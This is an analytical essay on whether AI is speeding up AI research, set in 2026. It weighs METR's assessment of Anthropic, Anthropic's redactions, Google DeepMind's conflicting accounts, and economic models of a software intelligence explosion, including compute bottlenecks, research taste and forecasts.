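Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 before it included recent internal models. People who see only the public models may therefore underestimate the acceleration.

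The choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its scores a better guide to real ability.

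METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score close to the maximum. Under the formula above, a rise from 97 to 98 percent implies about as much extra ability as a rise from 50 to 60 percent. A few errors in the answer key could therefore noticeably change a model's place on the index. Even with perfect answer keys, ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as ten points lower down, a problem Fithian also found with time horizons.

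### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive the same figure from METR's estimates and have shortened their forecasts as a result.

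METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other explanations besides AI remain, such as more researchers, more computing for experiments, better organisation, or one or two unusually good ideas. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, so that a return to normal looks like acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025.

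The public can't check how METR got from these possibilities to 80 percent because Anthropic redacted the reasons, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Readers can examine the evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause.

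METR also found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If both findings are right, AI can account for most of a near-doubling in speed while people still lead the most important work. This supports Clark's view that AI could greatly speed up progress without much original insight. The findings don't show that the gain came from work with automatic scores, because the public version has no separate figures for the stages of model training.

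### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the table included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the bottleneck details, outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it looked.

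Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. METR also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

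In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that included uncertainty the public report left out. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

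The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra explains that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimate doesn't quite settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest sustained rate may have been higher.

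METR reviewed the August document separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its own assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. A company that relies on scorable tests for early warning can lose that warning just as its models become more capable.

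### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work for longer on their own. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges.

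Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. An AI system may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. It also makes code so easy to produce that people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves, and many of those are probably not very valuable.

Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This figure could be roughly right even if overall progress has only doubled, because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

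1. A model's capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. Let f be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/f times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if f is a half and 2.5 times if f is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
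2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour (L) and computing for experiments (E). A simple model from economics, called Cobb–Douglas, makes the rate of improvement proportional to L^a × E^(1−a). If both matter equally, a is a half. With computing for experiments on its old path, improving algorithms x times as fast then takes x² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.

Cotra then allows for improvements becoming harder to find, which raises the estimate to about 10. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement depends on the value of a. If a were two-thirds, the second step would give about 3 to 5 times as much labour, and if a were one-third, it would give 8 to 27 times as much. For all of these values, a large gain in researchers' productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress when experiments remain scarce.

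Employees' estimates of their own productivity are also poor evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the coarse response options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

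### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a very different conclusion about itself in October 2026. The safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), found that AI research had not accelerated significantly end to end, and that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

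The 88 percent figure is hard to convert into a speed because it counts a change that needed one sentence of direction the same as one that a person mostly wrote. If people gave only brief directions, the work could go many times as fast even though they took part in nearly all of it. The steady index is more relevant to acceleration, although it has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave the *Financial Times* an interview that seemed to suggest the opposite. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term has a narrower meaning here than it often does. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems help researchers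 design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs by itself, and he stressed that people will keep overseeing it.

Both accounts can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before. Suppose improvements are getting harder to find, and without AI the laboratory would now advance at 80 percent of its old rate. If AI restores the old rate, a fifth of current progress depends on AI, but a chart of the capability index shows a straight line. The October report compares the present with the past, while Kavukcuoglu's statement is about what caused recent gains. METR's figure for Anthropic is also a comparison with the past, so AI's contribution there could be larger than the acceleration suggests.

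Timing might also explain some of the difference. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, starting with Argon. Work on the later three may have gone faster, but five weeks is too short to establish a trend. Faisal describes the four as having different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several variants close together without improving its best model any faster.

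Other changes at the laboratory make the cause harder to identify. In August, Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout there. One engineer said that Google usually reorganises struggling projects and reallocates computing and priorities. Recovery from a bad period could easily look like self-improvement, particularly if the company gave its researchers better AI tools at the same time.

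The setting may also have influenced the emphasis. In a safety report, evidence of acceleration can bring demands for stronger safeguards, whereas in an interview about new products it makes the company look successful. This is a reason to give the interview less weight than the index, but also to want an outside check on the index, like the one METR provided at Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's steady index doesn't contradict METR's finding either. The two companies may use AI differently or have different bottlenecks. Each also compared itself with a different period in its own history, and neither index covers much beyond tasks with clear answers.

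### The work that AI does and the work that people keep

If automatic feedback determines what AI can take over, one would expect companies to hand over work that can be scored automatically first and leave the rest to people. The table compares the three companies' accounts. The last column is an inference from the kinds of work involved.

| Company | Work AI does | Work people keep | Does the division follow the availability of a score? | Sources |
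|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Writing most merged code; speeding up training code | Directing and reviewing code; leading the most important parts of training | Partly, since people still review code that automated tests can check | Anthropic; Tom's Hardware; Bot Mutiny |
| Google DeepMind | Writing most production code; helping with architectures, settings, training data and debugging | Steering or contributing to about 88 percent of code changes; oversight | Largely, since small training runs can score most of this work | Google; Faisal; Decrypt |
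| OpenAI | Research and infrastructure code; technical help; monitoring runs | Setting research priorities; deciding what to scale | Largely, though technical help has no obvious score | OpenAI |

The division of work between AI and people mostly fits the prediction, most clearly at OpenAI. At all three companies, AI does a lot of coding, and people still control the overall direction.

Companies seem willing to let AI do work that can be scored automatically, but not to stop checking the results. Software tests are among the best automatic signals available, yet engineers at Anthropic still direct and review Claude's code. A program can pass its tests and still be badly designed, insecure or not what anyone wanted.

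Anthropic tests each new model on how much faster it can make training code run. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fast progress is least surprising on this kind of task, because running time is a clear score. Another of Anthropic's measurements suggests that AI is also improving at less clearly defined work. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026.

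The second result counts against the view that AI will stay limited to well-specified work, but how strongly depends on how Anthropic judged success. If people assessed whether the code did what the engineer had wanted, the result suggests that skills learned on scorable tasks carry over to vaguer ones. If automated tests decided, the instructions were vague but the outcome was still scorable. In either case the tasks were all coding tasks, and when Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, the models still did worse at work requiring judgment than at coding.

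Companies may also have reasons unrelated to ability for keeping decisions in human hands. Choosing what to train at full size can commit enormous sums, and executives have to answer for that choice to investors and regulators, so they might insist on making it themselves even if an AI system chose better. The lack of a score probably reinforces this, since the company could not easily find out that the AI system was better.

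A change in who controls computing would therefore be more informative than another rise in the amount of code. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents already control part of the computing that Google DeepMind uses to develop its next models. Participants at the CSET workshop hoped to track a similar sign, the share of computing that goes to experiments designed by AI. How much the agents' control matters depends on how large their share is, and on whether they choose which questions to investigate or only run variations on experiments that people have approved.

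## Models of self-improvement: whether the measurable part is enough

At the leading AI companies, AI now does much of the work that a computer can score, while people still choose the direction of research. Whether AI research could keep accelerating if this division lasted depends on how much the unscored work slows the rest. Several economists and forecasters have built models to estimate this.

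### The unscored work sets a ceiling

Amdahl's law, which came up in the debate at the CSET workshop, gives a first estimate. If a computer can score a share s of the work in a year-long project, and AI does that share k times as fast, the project takes (1 − s) + s/k years.

If s is 0.8 and k is 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so it finishes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the scorable work took no time, the project would still take 0.2 years, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 5.

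After the tenfold speed-up, unscored work takes up 71 percent of the project's time. Doubling k to 20 raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2, while doubling the speed of the unscored work instead would raise it to 5.6. A company in this position would gain more from quicker judgment than from even faster coding.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. This assumption would be wrong if running many experiments could replace judgment. If experiments replaced half of the unscored work in this example, s would rise to 0.9 and the ceiling would double to 10, as long as there were enough processors to run them.

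The law also assumes that the unscored work goes no faster than before, but engineers who no longer write code could help with it. How much they would help depends on the task. Ten people can investigate ten strange results at the same time, but they probably aren't ten times as fast as one person at deciding what to train at full size.

AI can also create unscored work, such as checking the agents' results. If that checking added a tenth of a year to the project, the ceiling would fall from 5 to 3.3.

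### From a speed-up to an explosion

Even a fivefold speed-up would not sustain itself. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better AI systems do better research, which produces still better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating without any additional processors. Davidson and Eth examined this possibility in 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

Whether it happens depends partly on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. A common model is:

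**growth rate of software = c × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^(−β)**

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The ratio r = λ ÷ β is the return to research effort, or roughly how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total effort put into it.

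Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of processors. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same processors run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to the software level. The growth rate is then proportional to (software level)^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and growth becomes about 15 percent faster each time the software level doubles. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and growth becomes about 10 percent slower with each doubling.

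Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

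This calculation assumes that AI can already do all the work, including the unscored part. If people kept a fixed 20 percent of the work, Amdahl's law would apply and the speed of progress would level off at five times its old level, whatever the value of r. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining work, which doubles the speed limit each time the human share halves.

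Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models improvements in both AI capability and efficiency. Better capabilities let AI do a larger share of research tasks, and better efficiency gives more output per processor on the tasks it already does. These correspond roughly to s, the share of work that is sped up, and k, the factor by which it is sped up, in Amdahl's law. An explosion needs both to grow, because if s stays at 0.8, the overall speed-up can't exceed 5 times, and if k stays at 10, it can't exceed 10 times.

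An explosion occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Capabilities were probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but efficiency was close to the threshold, and uncertainty about its growth rate accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The capabilities estimate may be too optimistic if the trend it is based on comes mostly from tasks with clear scores, because the tasks left for last are likely to lack them.

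### Experiments need processors

AI researchers could multiply quickly, but in a software-only explosion the processors for their experiments could not. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a standard formula from economics, in which L is the amount of AI labour and K the amount of computing, both relative to today. With equal weights it is:

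**pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The constant ρ describes how well labour can replace computing. At ρ = −1 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up, and as ρ approaches 0 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula that Cotra's calculation used. Forethought's example uses ρ = −0.2. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows and computing does not.

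| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the last column but barely changes the first. Data from a period when labour grew tenfold would therefore be a poor basis for predicting what millions of AI researchers could do.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well research labour and computing can substitute for each other. More labour could reduce the need for experiments if researchers used it to design and select them more carefully. Their main analysis suggested that the two are good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. A second version assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and it suggested that the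 two are not good substitutes. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with model size, which is a reason for doubt. This also complicates estimates of past progress. If a method helps more as models grow, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from more computing power, and that part would stop if computing power stopped growing.

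Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. In Davidson's invented example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing. Someone who compared only those two sizes could badly misjudge the method. But AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes much less in that time. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data.

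In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can need a great many processors to discover how to train its final model with less computing.

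Kaplan also considers validation loss an excellent research tool. It can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but it does not reflect later gains from reinforcement learning. An automated search that minimised this loss could therefore improve pretraining without yielding any information about reinforcement learning.

More processors might not remove every delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If a new generation of models takes nine months, including three for the final training run, doing everything else instantly would make the cycle only three times as fast. Companies could improve one model repeatedly through post-training, or find ways to train more efficiently, but nobody knows how much either would help.

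### Research taste as a replacement for processors

An AI researcher with better taste wastes fewer experiments, which has much the same effect as having more processors. This idea is central to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used to estimate the date from METR's time horizons, but it was unclear how long a horizon automation would require. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the company's engineers.

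After that point, the model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast taste improves. Some simulations produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. The model can therefore produce an explosion even when computing power for experiments is scarce, but only if AI improves at something beyond coding.

Until recently, estimates of how fast taste improves came from expert judgment. TasteVal measured this, but only for experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025, the compute multiplier had doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put this figure into the AI Futures Model, kept Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 values for the other settings, and ran 10,000 simulations.

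| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points for taste to double | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that each index point improves taste by the same proportion in frontier research as on TasteVal, which they call rate transfer. This assumption could hold even if AI systems were much worse at frontier research, as long as they improved at the same rate. But if they improved half as fast, taste would take 9.2 index points to double, and the extrapolation would be slower than Kokotajlo's original forecast.

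Frontier research differs from TasteVal in ways that could easily matter this much. Its experiments are larger, more of them run side by side, and their results are often less clear. The calculation also assumes that skill at choosing problems improves equally fast, and the poor results on TASTE give some reason to doubt this. The rate is uncertain even on TasteVal, with a 95 percent interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the value Kokotajlo had already chosen.

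A second calculation, which addresses more directly whether the measurable part is enough, uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each index point raises effective research effort by about 17 percent. Reports of how much AI already helps researchers implied a gain of only about 9 percent, but the paper left out research taste. At TasteVal's rate, each index point would make experimental computing about 16 percent more productive. How much this helps depends on the share of spending that goes to experiments directed by AI.

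At a company with no human researchers, the additional gain would be enough for an explosion across most of the paper's range of assumptions about how much it helps to have better AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the gain would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. So in this model, a modest amount of work that only people can do often prevents an explosion.

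### The November 2026 forecasts

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

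| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's contribution to research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

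The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all of these methods depend heavily on information from AI companies, mostly Anthropic.

The first method is the most fragile because it discards the great majority of simulations and relies on the few that matched METR's estimate. In those simulations, AI usually has better research taste today, typically about equal to a median human researcher's. That inference is reasonable if the model is right, but the model did not predict the speed-up, which is also evidence that it is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, simulated progress was slower. They considered several explanations for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

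The starting figure is uncertain too. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up implies that AI's own contribution was between 1.24-fold and 2.6-fold. The update is good evidence that the group's earlier forecasts were too slow, but much weaker evidence for any particular month in 2027.

### Would better scores bring general ability?

Even if automated research accelerates, the resulting AI systems might be good mainly at what their developers can measure. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) names this possibility after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

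Reed begins by claiming that AI systems mostly become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. Code is unusual because the written record is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of somebody doing the work step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

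The usual reply is that better algorithms will learn more from less data, but Reed argues that this can't help when the relevant data do not exist. Simulations have a similar problem, because AI researchers who have never seen a task done well cannot tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. Some information, such as what customers will want from a new product, does not exist until someone offers them the product. Reed concludes that general superintelligence will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

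Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark. If scores are this misleading in programming, they could be more so for jobs that are harder to simulate.

Reed's claim that skills hardly transfer is less secure. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that experimental taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress. A company could also test whether a new algorithm learns unfamiliar tasks quickly, without data on every task the algorithm will eventually face. Reed doubts that a data centre could supply problems varied enough for such a test. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that neither a shortage of data nor a gap between laboratory and real-world performance would stop an intelligence explosion.

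Chan, Winter and colleagues take a position between the two. They point out that agents doing AI research can quickly test whether a change helps, while progress in biology may have to wait for slower, more expensive feedback. An intelligence explosion could then produce systems that are extraordinary at AI research but much less impressive at medicine. That would give society more time in some areas, but it would not make such systems safe, because AI could, for example, become superhuman at hacking long before it could run a company.

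### Data, complexity and organisation

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, agrees in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that a computer can easily check some parts of AI research, such as lowering the loss or processing more text per second. But he says these parts don't limit progress. Researchers also look through data, build up intuitions and start ambitious training runs on little more than a hunch.

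Lambert cites the Tülu 3 model, where a small set of examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning too. He considers this a lucky find that steadily optimizing for a higher score would not have produced. He also expects progress to slow as AI systems become more complex, and doubts that companies will give AI researchers control of billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing.

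There is good evidence that data matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public data and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models and methods. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the comparison may undervalue methods whose benefits grow with scale.

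But important work can still be scored. Patel and Han measured the value of data by training models and testing them on benchmarks, and an agent could do the same, often with models as small as those in *DataDecide*. An automated search could have found the Tülu 3 result if it had tested every dataset on a wide range of skills. It would be more likely to miss benefits that no existing benchmark covers.

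One reader replied to Lambert that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In that scenario, perfect automated coding speeds up research only about fivefold, the same as the ceiling in the example with s = 0.8. Reaching 25-fold requires AI systems that beat people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The reader thought even fivefold was too high for coding alone and guessed threefold. The reader therefore disagreed with Lambert mostly about how soon AI would learn the other parts of research.

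Lambert has since moved closer to the optimists on engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects AI models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. This would make experiments much easier and good ideas more valuable relative to good execution, but he does not expect it to change the nature of the models dramatically.

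The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the obstacle will remain even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. He points out that many companies now use AI to write nearly all of their code, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. AI research may be different, since METR found a larger acceleration at Anthropic. But METR's estimate relies on benchmarks, and Narayanan worries that real progress often becomes clear only in retrospect.

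### Helping without being good at research

Daniel Paleka points out in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that AI could speed up research a great deal while remaining poor at doing it alone. It could turn instructions into code, run the experiments, look for bugs and report anything suspicious. Developers can build rewards for these tasks or train models to imitate their own researchers. A person would still choose the ideas but would find out much sooner whether they worked.

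If Paleka is right, the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations are weak evidence of how much AI is helping at Anthropic or OpenAI. Faster feedback might also improve the human part of the work. A researcher who learns the result of an experiment in a day instead of a week gets seven times as many chances to correct a bad intuition. Having people approve every idea would still limit the speed-up, but their decisions would give developers more data for training AI to make such decisions itself.

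Paleka considers that last step difficult because evidence that an idea was good is sparse and may arrive long after the idea itself. This is a reason to expect research judgment to improve more slowly, but models have still improved at some kinds of judgment, including the experimental taste that TasteVal measures. Chan, Winter and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas would succeed or which next step was worth taking.

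Progress in judgment can also be hard to see. Suppose a good research plan has to get ten independent things right. A model that gets each one right 60 percent of the time produces a fully sound plan less than 1 percent of the time. At 80 percent it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. People who judged only whether the plans were usable would see almost no progress for a long time, then a sudden improvement. Giving partial credit would reveal the progress earlier.

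This argument can't explain every poor result. TASTE tests only whether a model can pick the better of two proposals, so if models' judgment were gradually approaching the experts', each newer model should have scored a little higher, but this did not happen.
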